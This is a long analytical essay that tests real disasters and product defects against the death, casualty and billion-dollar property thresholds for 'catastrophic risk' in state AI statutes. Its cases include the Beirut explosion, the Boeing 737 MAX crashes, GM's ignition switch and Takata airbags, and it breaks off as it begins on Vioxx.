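- On March 21, 2019, chemical waste ignited and exploded at a plant in Xiangshui, in eastern China. Official investigators counted 78 deaths and 76 serious injuries, and put the direct economic loss at 1.99 billion yuan, just under $300 million.
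- On April 26, 2025, containers of chemicals exploded at Shahid Rajaee port, near Bandar Abbas in Iran. Officials first announced 70 deaths, then lowered the toll to 57 after tests showed that they had counted some remains more than once. More than 1,000 people had injuries.

The Toulouse explosion is the clearest case of a disaster that crosses both statutory thresholds despite killing fewer than fifty people. It killed 31, so only 20 serious injuries, fewer than one in a hundred of the injured, would be enough to cross the casualty threshold. Even at the low end of the insurers' range, with a quarter taken off for injury claims, damage to buildings would be slightly above a billion dollars, and the same damage would cost much more today.

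Loss estimates for the Tianjin explosions vary widely by source. The State Council's investigators put the direct economic loss at 6.87 billion yuan, just over a billion dollars. China's standard for that figure includes medical costs, rescue and payments to families, so the property loss within it could be below the billion-dollar threshold. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimated the insured property loss alone at $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. The insurers' figure is better for this purpose because they had a direct record of claims from the owners of the cars and cargo.

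The official figure for direct losses at Xiangshui is below the billion-dollar threshold for property damage. Its total cost is less certain, because that figure leaves out lost production, and the local government closed the whole chemical park afterwards. The death toll at Bandar Abbas exceeds the fifty-death threshold by seven. Iran appears to have published no detailed assessment that separates physical damage from lost trade, so it is unclear whether either the property damage or the total cost reached a billion dollars.

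The smallest explosion on the list destroyed part of a plant near Hyderabad, India, on June 30, 2025, where the company Sigachi made a cellulose powder for tablets. Officials confirmed 46 deaths and later presumed eight other workers dead after finding no identifiable remains. The explosion passes the fifty-death threshold only if those eight count. A court can accept a death without a body, so 54 is the better figure. The choice hardly matters under the casualty threshold, which also includes serious injuries, because about 30 people were injured and only five of those injuries would need to be serious.

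### Beirut: how a forgotten cargo killed more than 200 people

In late 2013 the *Rhosus*, a cargo ship sailing from Georgia to Mozambique, stopped in Beirut with about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. Port officials found the ship unfit to sail and detained it. The owner abandoned it, and in 2014 the port moved the cargo to a warehouse, Hangar 12. Customs officials wrote to the courts several times asking for permission to sell the cargo or send it abroad. It stayed in the hangar for almost six years, near a store of fireworks.

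Ammonium nitrate does not burn by itself, and farmers use it safely in large quantities. It contains its own oxygen, however, and when a large heap gets hot enough it breaks down almost entirely into gas:

2 NH₄NO₃ → 2 N₂ + O₂ + 4 H₂O

The reaction gives off heat, which speeds up the breakdown of nearby material. Gas and heat can escape from a small, open pile, but they cannot escape fast enough from a big heap inside a building. The pressure rises until the reaction can pass through the heap as a detonation, a shock wave that travels faster than sound. Contamination with fuel increases the danger.

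On the afternoon of August 4, 2020, a fire started in the hangar. Its cause remains disputed. The authorities sent nine firefighters and a paramedic without telling them what was inside. The fireworks began to go off, and shortly after 6 p.m. the ammonium nitrate detonated, killing all ten. Crowded residential districts begin a few hundred metres from the port. The smoke had drawn many people to windows and balconies, and nobody had ordered them away, so flying glass caused a large share of the injuries.

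Even so, most of the cargo probably did not explode. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation, which sent a team at Lebanon's request, estimated that only about 552 tonnes did. The rest may have scattered, burnt or left the port before the fire. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the amount that explodes:

distance ∝ (mass of explosive)^(1/3)

The full cargo was about five times the FBI's figure. Blast distance grows with the cube root of the explosive mass, so if the whole cargo had detonated, the same pressures would have reached 1.7 times as far and covered almost three times the area.

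The explosion killed about 218 people and injured some 7,000. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that investigated the disaster, reported that at least 150 of the injured were permanently disabled. The deaths and permanent disabilities alone add up to about 368 casualties, and counting every serious injury would make the total much higher.

Within weeks of the explosion, the World Bank, working with the European Union and the United Nations, estimated physical damage at $3.8 billion to $4.6 billion. It separately estimated lost economic output at $2.9 billion to $3.5 billion. Even the low estimate of physical damage is almost four times the billion-dollar threshold.

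### The sixteen disasters scored

The money scores below use the figures discussed above, in the prices of the time unless the table gives another year. These cases are well known because they were unusually deadly or costly, so the share that crosses each threshold does not show how often such disasters happen.

| Disaster | Death line | Casualty line | Property line | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
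| Hyatt Regency, 1981 | Yes (114) | Yes | No | No |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | Yes (167) | Yes | Yes ($1.8 billion, 2013 prices) | Yes |
| Toulouse, 2001 | No (31) | Yes | Yes (about $1.4 billion or more) | Yes |
| Station nightclub, 2003 | Yes (100) | Yes | No | No |
| Rana Plaza, 2013 | Yes (1,132 or more) | Yes | No | No |
| Tianjin, 2015 | Yes (173) | Yes (231) | Yes ($2.5–3.5 billion) | Yes |
| Grenfell Tower, 2017 | Yes (72) | Yes (92) | No | Yes (about $1.5 billion) |
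| Brumadinho, 2019 | Yes (270) | Yes | Open | Yes (about $7 billion) |
| Xiangshui, 2019 | Yes (78) | Yes (154) | No (under $0.3 billion) | Open |
| Beirut, 2020 | Yes (218) | Yes (368 or more) | Yes ($3.8–4.6 billion) | Yes |
| Surfside, 2021 | Yes (98) | Yes | No (about $0.1 billion) | Yes (over $1 billion) |
| Kočani, 2025 | Yes (63) | Yes | No | No |
| Bandar Abbas, 2025 | Yes (57) | Yes | Open | Open |
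| Sigachi, 2025 | Yes (54; 46 confirmed) | Yes | No | No |
| Wang Fuk Court, 2025 | Yes (168) | Yes | No (under $0.9 billion) | Yes (about $1.07 billion) |
| Crans-Montana, 2026 | No (41) | Yes (over 120) | No | Probably not |

Piper Alpha, Toulouse, Tianjin and Beirut meet both statutory thresholds. Ten other disasters meet only the casualty threshold, and Brumadinho and Bandar Abbas meet at least the casualty threshold. None of the sixteen meets only the property threshold, although Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killed 11 people and cost tens of billions of dollars.

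## The Boeing 737 MAX: one design flaw, two crashes

Each of the fires and explosions above happened in one place over a few hours or days, so few would dispute that each was a single incident. It is harder to say whether the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX count as one incident or two, because the same software flaw contributed to both. Lion Air 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157. Either crash crosses the fifty-death threshold by itself, but the classification would matter for a flaw that killed 40 people at a time.

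### How one faulty sensor pushed the nose down

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. When the aircraft flew with its nose high, the engines produced lift, which tended to raise the nose further. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX after little retraining, so the new model had to handle like the old one. The company therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. A wing loses lift if this angle grows too steep.

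MCAS worked in four steps:

1. A flight computer read the angle of attack from one of two vanes on the nose, without checking it against the other.
2. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds, roughly half its range in that direction.
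3. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column. Pulling the column back, which stopped a runaway stabiliser on older 737s, did not stop MCAS.
4. Five seconds after the pilots released the switches, MCAS started again if the reading was still too high.

A vane stuck on a high reading therefore set off the same push repeatedly. The remedy was for the pilots to cut power to the stabiliser motor with two other switches and turn a wheel by hand.

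Boeing counted on pilots to do this quickly. Its safety analysis followed official guidance that crews would respond within three seconds, according to the Indonesian accident report cited in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing already had evidence against that assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month inquiry, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the episode in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

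Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but one of its hazard tables kept the earlier limit. In 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the crew manual. Most MAX pilots first learned of the system from a Boeing message on November 10, 2018, twelve days after the Lion Air crash.

### The two flights

On October 28, 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a replacement vane that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly on the next flight, but the crew cut the power to the motor and landed safely in Jakarta. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the defect entry after that flight was incomplete and nobody repaired the fault.

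Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS activated after they retracted the flaps, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter than MCAS's nose-down commands, so the stabiliser moved a little further each time. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. A diver also died while recovering bodies, which makes the toll 190 if a court traces his death to the crash.

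On Ethiopian 302 the left vane failed just after take-off, and its reading jumped to almost 60 degrees above that of the right one. This crew had instructions that the Lion Air pilots had lacked, and they cut the power to the motor. By then the nose was low and the engines were still at take-off thrust. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabiliser stopped the pilots from turning the wheel by hand. About two and a half minutes later they apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off.

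Investigators agree that MCAS mattered but disagree about the importance of other factors. The Ethiopian report, excerpted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS. The US safety board, the NTSB (2023), objected that the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to the crew's performance, and thought a bird had probably broken the vane. Neither point would rule out a finding that MCAS contributed materially.

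### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

On December 3, 2018, five weeks after Lion Air 610, FAA staff estimated how many more aircraft would crash if Boeing did not repair MCAS. The answer was more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. They assumed that:

- the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and fly for about 30 years;
- pilots would have the FAA's emergency instructions of November 2018, which described the symptoms and the remedy but did not mention MCAS;
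- one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS acted on a false reading;
- each crash would kill everyone on board, plus five bystanders for every 100 people in the aircraft.

That works out to about 190 deaths per crash and one crash every two years. Worldwide, civil airliners have recently had 1.7 accidental crashes a year that killed more than fifty people, so leaving this one flaw unrepaired would have raised that rate by almost a third.

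The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, because it expected Boeing to have a repair ready by July 2019. Its own figures made the wait look tolerable. Fifteen crashes over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years is one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. Boeing had delivered about 240 MAX aircraft by the first crash and 387 by the second, and 132 days passed between them:

315 aircraft × 0.36 years ≈ 114 aircraft-years

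114 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 0.012 expected crashes

On that estimate, the chance of a second crash before March 10, 2019 was about 1.2%. The assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly looks much too generous, though the second crash may have been bad luck. Counting that crash, three crews had faced MCAS with a faulty vane in airline service, two of them in the same aircraft, and only one had landed. If half of all crews failed, the same arithmetic would give a 45% chance of a second crash in those 132 days. Three flights are too few to measure a failure rate, but they fit a rate near one half far better than one in 100. The committee's staff also thought the assumption far too optimistic, partly because of the test pilot's slow reaction.

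The estimate is unusual because it quantified the risk of future crashes. Under the AI statutes, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable, and after December 2018 another MAX crash was foreseeable to anyone at the FAA who had read the analysis. The committee never established which senior officials had read it.

### What the crashes cost, and how little of it was property

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days of the second crash, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. Before then, Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare the readings from both vanes, act only once each time they rose too high, and never push harder than the pilots could counter by pulling back.

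Boeing set out most of the cost in its annual reports. In the report for 2019, it put compensation to airlines at $8.3 billion after insurance and the extra cost of building 737s more slowly at $6.3 billion. Over the next two years, it also recorded about $4.5 billion in costs for a factory that was idle and then ran far below capacity.

In January 2021, Boeing settled a criminal charge with the Justice Department for a little over $2.5 billion. The fine was $243.6 million, though headlines often treated the whole sum as a fine. Another $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families, and $1.77 billion, which Boeing had already included in its $8.3 billion, went to airlines. Under a second agreement, in 2025, Boeing had to pay or invest $1.14 billion more. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), a Reuters story, divides it into $444.5 million for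 the families, a new fine of $243.6 million and $455 million for safety and compliance.

| Item | Amount | Property damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft destroyed | At most $0.24 billion | Yes |
| Compensation to airlines, by the end of 2019 | $8.3 billion | Only if lost use counts |
| Higher cost of building 737s | $6.3 billion | No |
| Idle and slow production, 2020–2021 | $4.5 billion | No |
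| 2021 settlement, without the airlines' share | $0.74 billion | No |
| 2025 agreement | $1.14 billion | No |
| Total | About $21 billion | |

The total excludes Boeing's private settlements with families, most of which are confidential. By July 2020, Boeing had settled more than 90% of the Lion Air death claims in US federal court, according to The Business Standard's *Events in Boeing's 737 MAX crisis*. Claims that go to trial can cost far more. An Illinois jury awarded one family $29 million, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. At $29 million per death, the 346 deaths would cost Boeing about $10 billion.

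Lost sales are also missing from the total. Revenue from Boeing's airliner business fell from $57.5 billion in 2018 to $32.3 billion in 2019, mostly because it could not deliver the MAX. That drop overstates the loss, because much of the money arrived later, when deliveries resumed, and Boeing saved the cost of building any aircraft it never built. Customers cancelled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, but air travel had collapsed in the pandemic by then, so the crashes explain only some of the cancellations.

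The total cost was about twenty times the billion-dollar threshold, but the destroyed property was worth far less than a billion dollars. Boeing's list price for the MAX 8 was about $122 million, which puts the two aircraft at about a quarter of a billion dollars, and airlines paid roughly half the list price or less. One aircraft fell into the sea and the other into an open field, where there was little else to destroy.

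The crashes would pass the billion-dollar property threshold only if lost use counted as property damage. The standard American liability policy for businesses does count it, even when nobody has physically harmed the property. Airlines could not use 387 aircraft for about 20 months. At a rent of roughly $350,000 a month for a new MAX 8, that use was worth about $2.7 billion. But the airlines still owned the aircraft and later flew them again, and the AI statutes refer only to "damage to, or loss of, property". Legislators who wanted to include lost use could have borrowed the insurers' wording.

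A lawyer could argue instead that the grounded aircraft lost value. At about $50 million each, they were worth some $19 billion, so a fall of just over 5% would amount to a billion dollars. But the crashes only revealed a flaw the aircraft already had, so this argument has the same weakness as counting the cladding on other British buildings after Grenfell. Boeing's shares also lost more than $25 billion in value in the two trading days after the second crash, but that loss cannot count because the statutes exclude equity.

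On the natural reading, the 737 MAX therefore falls well short of the billion-dollar threshold for property damage, even though its design flaw was one of the most expensive product defects ever.

### The criminal case

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The same day, it agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid the settlement and improved its compliance. Prosecutors took only one of the two employees to trial, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

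In May 2024, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea. Under the new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea in May 2025 and signed the second agreement. According to Fortune (2025), it argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and that the company had made "significant changes" to its quality control and anti-fraud programmes.

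O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability", but that he had no authority to refuse it. Some of the families appealed. Boeing's lawyer told the appeal judges that more than 60 other families supported the deal. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) covers the judges' decision.

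The families' appeal failed on March 31, 2026. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), three Fifth Circuit judges held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately and that victims have no right to appeal the dismissal itself. The court refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*), which leaves the Supreme Court as the families' only route of appeal. Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

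### One incident or two

One argument for counting the two crashes as a single incident is that they shared a cause. The decisions to rely on one vane and to say nothing to pilots put the same flaw into both aircraft, and it acted in the same way on both flights. The deaths have also been treated as a group in law. Prosecutors brought one charge for both crashes, and the 2025 fund pays the same amount for each of the 346 victims. A lawyer for the families, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, stresses the trial court's finding that one conspiracy "directly and proximately" killed all of them. A judge who construes California's act liberally could conclude that a developer should not escape the threshold just because the deaths its mistake caused happened in separate events.

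Insurance disputes lend this some support, since many American courts count "occurrences" under a policy by their cause. But the best-known dispute, over the World Trade Center, ended in split verdicts. Two hijacked airliners struck the towers about 17 minutes apart in a single plot, and the owner's insurers disagreed over whether to pay once or twice. In 2004, one jury found a single occurrence for most of the insurers whose policy form defined the word to include a series of similar causes. Another jury found two occurrences for insurers whose forms, like the AI statutes, did not define the word.

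There are also reasons to count the crashes as two disasters. They happened 132 days apart, to different airlines on different continents, after different faults in the vanes. Aviation rules treat each as a separate accident, and each had its own investigation. The FAA and Boeing also had time to prevent the second crash by grounding the fleet, stopping deliveries or telling pilots more. The FAA issued its instructions on November 7 and had its estimate of future crashes in December. Boeing told American Airlines pilots in November that a repair would take perhaps six weeks, then delivered nearly 150 more aircraft. In January the FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS but never finished the report, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The second crash therefore resulted from both the original design and several months of new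 decisions.

California's legislature removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from its bill, which also weakens the case for counting the two crashes together. The best evidence for linking them is of a conspiracy, which is a scheme, and of a flaw left in place for months, which is a course of conduct.

The two crashes are better counted as two incidents. A workable rule is that events with a common cause are separate incidents if somebody had a realistic chance to stop the later ones after the first, and one incident otherwise. Under this rule, a faulty update that sent 40 airliners into dives on the same afternoon would be one incident. So would the World Trade Center attack, because the 17 minutes between impacts was too short to prevent the second.

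If MCAS had been in small turboprops and two of them had crashed months apart, killing 40 people each, neither crash would have crossed the fifty-death threshold under this rule, despite the total of 80 deaths. Yet the manufacturer's failure to act after the first crash would make its conduct worse. A court could count the deaths together only by reading "single incident" as if it still included the deleted words.

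Counting the two crashes as one disaster or two makes very little difference for the MAX itself. Each crash killed more than fifty people, and the two destroyed aircraft together were worth less than a billion dollars. If lost use did count as property damage, the second crash, Ethiopian 302, would cross the billion-dollar threshold alone, because regulators grounded the fleet only after it and nearly all the lost use would belong to it. Merging the crashes would reduce the number of large airliner accidents in 2016–2025 from 17 to 16.

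## Car defects whose deaths accumulate over years

Car defects raise a more extreme form of the problem seen with the 737 MAX, where one flaw caused separate crashes. A car carries only a few people, so no ordinary crash kills close to fifty, but a single faulty part can kill more than a hundred people over a decade. The best-known American cases are General Motors' ignition switch, Takata's airbag inflators, Firestone's tyres, the Ford Pinto's fuel tank and Toyota's unintended acceleration.

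### How a loose switch turned off the airbags

In 2002, GM began making an ignition switch for small cars such as the Saturn Ion and later the Chevrolet Cobalt. A spring-loaded plunger was supposed to hold the key in the "run" position. Tests of a prototype showed that the key turned more easily than GM's own specification allowed, but the engineer in charge approved the switch anyway, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. The defect could then turn a survivable crash into a fatal one:

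1. The car left the road or hit something small, or the driver's knee knocked the keys. The key slipped from "run" to "accessory" or "off", more easily if the key ring was heavy.
2. The engine stopped and the driver lost power steering.
3. The airbag system lost power too.
4. The car hit something bigger, such as a tree, and the front airbags did not inflate.

GM engineers considered repairs in 2004 and 2005, after drivers complained of stalling. The company decided the stalls were not a safety problem and rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. By spring 2012, GM staff knew the switch could disable the airbags. Carmakers must report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, within five days, but GM took about 20 months.

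GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 2.6 million. A GM slide published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) put the cost of repairing the first 709,741 at $14.2 million to $37.7 million, or $20 to $53 each.

### How the count rose from 13 deaths to 124

GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch. It then hired Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who had run the September 11 victims' compensation fund, to decide who should receive money. GM set no limit on the total and could not appeal his decisions.

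The fund's rules appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015). The crash had to involve a listed model with an unrepaired switch. The car's airbags must not have inflated, because that would prove it still had power. The switch also had to be the "proximate cause" of the death or injury, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible. Claimants could use police reports, photographs, repair records or data from the car's crash recorder as evidence. Feinberg accepted indirect evidence because many crashes were years old and, as he told WardsAuto, "The car is gone".

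The final report, which Autoblog (2015) reproduced, gives these totals:

| Type of claim | Filed | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 473 | 124 | 26% |
| Gravest injuries, such as paralysis or brain damage | 280 | 18 | 6% |
| Other injuries needing prompt hospital or medical treatment | 3,590 | 257 | 7% |
| All claims | 4,343 | 399 | 9% |

The number of death claims accepted by GM's compensation fund rose slowly as staff worked through the files. Fortune's *Number of GM victims who can receive compensation rises to 19* (2014) reports 19 accepted death claims, and the GM Ignition Compensation Claims Resolution Facility's *Detailed Overall Program Statistics* (2015) lists 56 by February 2015. The accepted count therefore passed fifty about a year after the recall began, although many of the victims had died years earlier.

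Part of the increase came from a wider definition of a victim. GM's count of 13 left out people in the back seat, according to the International Business Times, while the fund also accepted pedestrians and people in other cars. GM also sent more than five million notices to current and former owners, which reached families who had never connected a crash with the switch. The fund accepted claims regardless of the driver's mistakes. In 92 of the 124 deaths, the file contained clear evidence of speeding, drink or drugs, an unfastened seat belt or similar behaviour.

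The total of 124 could be too high, because the fund did no engineering analysis of individual crashes. Frontal airbags reduce a driver's risk of death in a frontal crash by roughly 30%. If the faulty switch had only disabled the airbags, about 37 of the 124 victims would have lived with a working switch. The number would be higher if the switch also caused some of the crashes by stalling the engine, but at least one crash in six would need to have begun that way for the estimate to pass fifty.

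The total could also be too low, since some families never filed and others had lost the evidence. The Associated Press' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5M on 399 claims* reported at least 169 linked deaths. GM had acknowledged only 15 by September 2015. The fund's count is the best of the three for judging material contribution, because Feinberg's staff reviewed each death and the law does not require the switch to be the only cause.

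### Why ten deaths a year are hard to see

The 124 deaths happened over about 12 years, or roughly ten a year. About 37,000 people a year died on American roads in that period:

10 ÷ 37,000 ≈ 0.03%

A yearly count of 37,000 varies by about 190 through chance alone, so nobody could notice ten extra deaths in the national total.

Looking only at the recalled models helps less than it might seem. American cars at the time had roughly 12 occupant deaths a year for every 100,000 cars. At that rate, 2.6 million cars would have about 310 deaths a year without any defect, give or take 18. Over N years, the extra deaths add up to 10N, while the random variation grows only to the square root of 310N. The extra deaths reach twice the random variation when:

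10N = 2 × √(310N), which gives N ≈ 12

An analyst would have needed about 12 years of data and the exact number of deaths to expect from cars without defects.

The defect was easier to find among crashes in which the airbags should have inflated but did not. GM's slide listed 23 such reports among the 709,741 cars. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, the engineer who had approved the original switch approved a stronger spring and plunger in April 2006 but kept the old part number. Newer cars had fewer airbag failures, but GM's records showed the same switch in old and new cars, which misled its investigators by making the switch seem unrelated to the failures.

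### Takata's exploding inflators

An airbag inflator is a metal canister of propellant that burns in a fraction of a second and fills the bag with gas. Takata, a Japanese supplier, used ammonium nitrate, the compound that exploded at Beirut. It failed as follows:

1. Over years of humidity and changing temperatures, the propellant broke down.
2. In a crash, the damaged propellant burned too fast.
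3. The pressure burst the canister.
4. Metal fragments flew through the bag into the driver's or passenger's face, neck or chest.

NHTSA has confirmed 28 US deaths from Takata airbags and counts at least 400 alleged injuries. US recalls cover about 67 million of the airbags. The death count was still at least 28 in November 2026, according to *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk* (2026).

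These deaths average fewer than two a year, which is far too few to show up in road statistics. Investigators could identify them because ordinary crashes rarely leave a fragment in a driver's neck. Even so, identification can take years. In 2024, NHTSA confirmed a 2018 death in Alabama after Honda supplied new information (Insurance Journal, 2024). The cause of death was hard to establish because the car had crashed at high speed.

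The American death toll does not cross fifty, but the combined count of deaths and serious injuries almost certainly does, because only 23 of the 400 injuries would need to be serious.

The worldwide toll is less certain. Fortune (2016) reported five deaths in Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Driver who died in 2022 crash killed by metal fragment* reports that a Singapore coroner attributed the death to a Takata inflator in January 2026. France has reported well over a dozen deaths, mostly in its hot and humid overseas territories. With the American deaths, the total is close to fifty and possibly above it.

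### Tyres, fuel tanks and pedals

**Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers.** The tread and outer steel belt of some Firestone tyres peeled away at motorway speeds, especially in hot weather. Ford had recommended a low tyre pressure, which let the tyres flex more and heat up. The Explorer was tall and often rolled over when a tyre failed. NHTSA linked the tyres to 271 deaths and more than 800 injuries, based mostly on complaints. Ford and Firestone blamed each other, but both the tyre and the vehicle could have contributed materially to the deaths.

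The insurer State Farm noticed the pattern first. By July 1998, one of its analysts had found 21 tyre failures in the company's claims files and told NHTSA, which did not open an investigation until May 2000. Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres that August.

**The Ford Pinto.** Ford placed the fuel tank of this small 1970s car behind the rear axle. A rear collision could push the tank into bolts on the axle housing and tear out the filler pipe, spilling petrol that could catch fire. In 1978, NHTSA counted 27 deaths and 24 non-fatal burn injuries. The total of 51 crosses the casualty threshold by one, but only if every burn was serious and the count includes one victim who apparently died from the impact. A 1977 magazine investigation had estimated at least 500 deaths, which would cross both thresholds.

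**Toyota's unintended acceleration.** Floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal in some Toyotas, and other pedals were slow to return. In the clearest case, a badly fitted mat trapped the pedal of a Lexus near San Diego in August 2009, and the crash killed four people. By May 2010, NHTSA had received complaints alleging 89 deaths. Many were filed after the recalls made the news and concerned crashes from years before.

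Most of those deaths have not been linked conclusively to a defect. NASA engineers found no electronic fault that could explain the crashes. In most of the cars with usable crash recorders, the driver had not pressed the brake, which suggests that many had pressed the accelerator by mistake. Complaints are much weaker evidence than the GM fund's accepted claims. The fund rejected almost three-quarters of the death claims it received, and a similar review could reduce the count of 89 deaths to well below fifty.

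### Costs and scores

GM's fund offered $594.5 million, the company forfeited $900 million to the government, and it agreed to pay $575 million to settle a shareholder suit and more than 1,300 death and injury claims. *GM fund approves $594.5 million in ignition claims* (Shepardson, 2015) gives a total of more than $2 billion, which these three items account for. The Associated Press reported GM's figure of over $5.3 billion, which probably includes repairs from its other recalls that year. Car owners received another $120 million in a 2020 settlement, according to Hagens Berman, the law firm that represented them.

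The other totals vary widely:

- Takata agreed in 2017 to pay $1 billion in fines and compensation, then went bankrupt. Estimates of the full recall cost run as high as $24 billion.
- Ford took a $2.1 billion charge after tax in 2001 to replace another 13 million Firestone tyres.
- Toyota paid a $1.2 billion criminal penalty and settled owners' claims for up to $1.6 billion.
- Ford recalled 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars in 1978 for tens of millions of dollars, far below a billion even at today's prices.

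| Defect | Any single crash | Death line, whole defect | Casualty line, whole defect | Property line, whole defect | Total cost, whole defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Pinto | No on all four | No (27) | Borderline (51 at most) | No | No |
| Firestone tyres | No on all four | Yes (271) | Yes | No | Yes (over $2 billion) |
| Toyota | No on all four | Open (89 alleged) | Open | No | Yes (up to $2.8 billion) |
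| Takata, US only | No on all four | No (28) | Yes, almost certainly | No | Yes (over $1 billion) |
| GM switch | No on all four | Yes (124) | Yes | No | Yes (over $2 billion) |

None of the defects crosses the property threshold, because the wrecked cars were worth too little. Even at $20,000 each, 399 wrecked GM cars would be worth about $8 million. Lost resale value on the recalled cars doesn't count, because the recall, like the grounding of the 737 MAX, only revealed a flaw that was already there. If it did count, a loss of only $385 on each of GM's 2.6 million recalled cars would come to a billion dollars.

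### Recall law counts defects

A rule that counts each incident separately ranks GM's ignition switch, which killed 124 people in many small crashes, below a nightclub fire that kills 51. It also ignores how much the manufacturer knew. A fire is over in minutes, while GM had years in which it could have prevented later deaths. Counting the crashes together would bring the switch under the rule, but that reading of the law is as hard to defend here as it is for the 737 MAX.

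A defender of the per-incident rule can answer that American recall law already addresses deaths that accumulate slowly, because it applies to a defect in a group of vehicles whether or not anyone has died. Takata's national recall grew to nearly 34 million vehicles in May 2015, when regulators had linked six deaths worldwide to its air bag inflators, according to *U.S Department of Transportation Announces Steps to Address Takata Air Bag Defects* (2015). The Honda and Toyota recalls of November 2026 followed tests that showed early signs of decay, before any of those inflators had ruptured. After the Firestone deaths, Congress also required manufacturers to send NHTSA regular data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims so that the agency could spot patterns earlier.

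This is a good answer for cars, where a fifty-death threshold would only delay action, but it depends on somebody recognising the defect and being able to find the vehicles. GM did not report its defective switch until 20 months after staff understood the problem. A recall may not reach the makers of a newer type of faulty inflator at all. Reuters' *Eleventh US motorist death tied to banned Chinese airbag component* describes 13 crashes since May 2023, which killed 11 people and seriously injured two. NHTSA blames replacement inflators from a Chinese company, which disputes that it made them. The agency banned the parts in April 2026 but cannot estimate how many are in American cars, because importers probably brought them in illegally (NHTSA, 2026).

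The AI laws have no such recall system. A state agency could notice a pattern in the incident reports that developers must file, but 124 deaths in separate incidents would not meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

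## Deaths that can be estimated but not named: medicines and diesel emissions

GM's compensation fund could review each crash to judge whether the ignition switch had contributed to it. That method fails when a product makes a common illness more common. The painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, but many of its users would have had heart attacks anyway, and doctors cannot tell which ones the drug caused. Researchers can estimate how many deaths such a product added, but they cannot identify the people it killed.

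### The trials of Vioxx

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx, Merck's brand of rofecoxib, in 1999. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen block two forms of an enzyme, one linked to inflammation and one that helps protect the stomach. Vioxx blocked only the first, so it caused fewer ulcers.

Merck tested that advantage in a trial called VIGOR, which compared a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 arthritis patients. According to the review *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach and bowel damage, but patients taking it had about five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen had protected its users' hearts.

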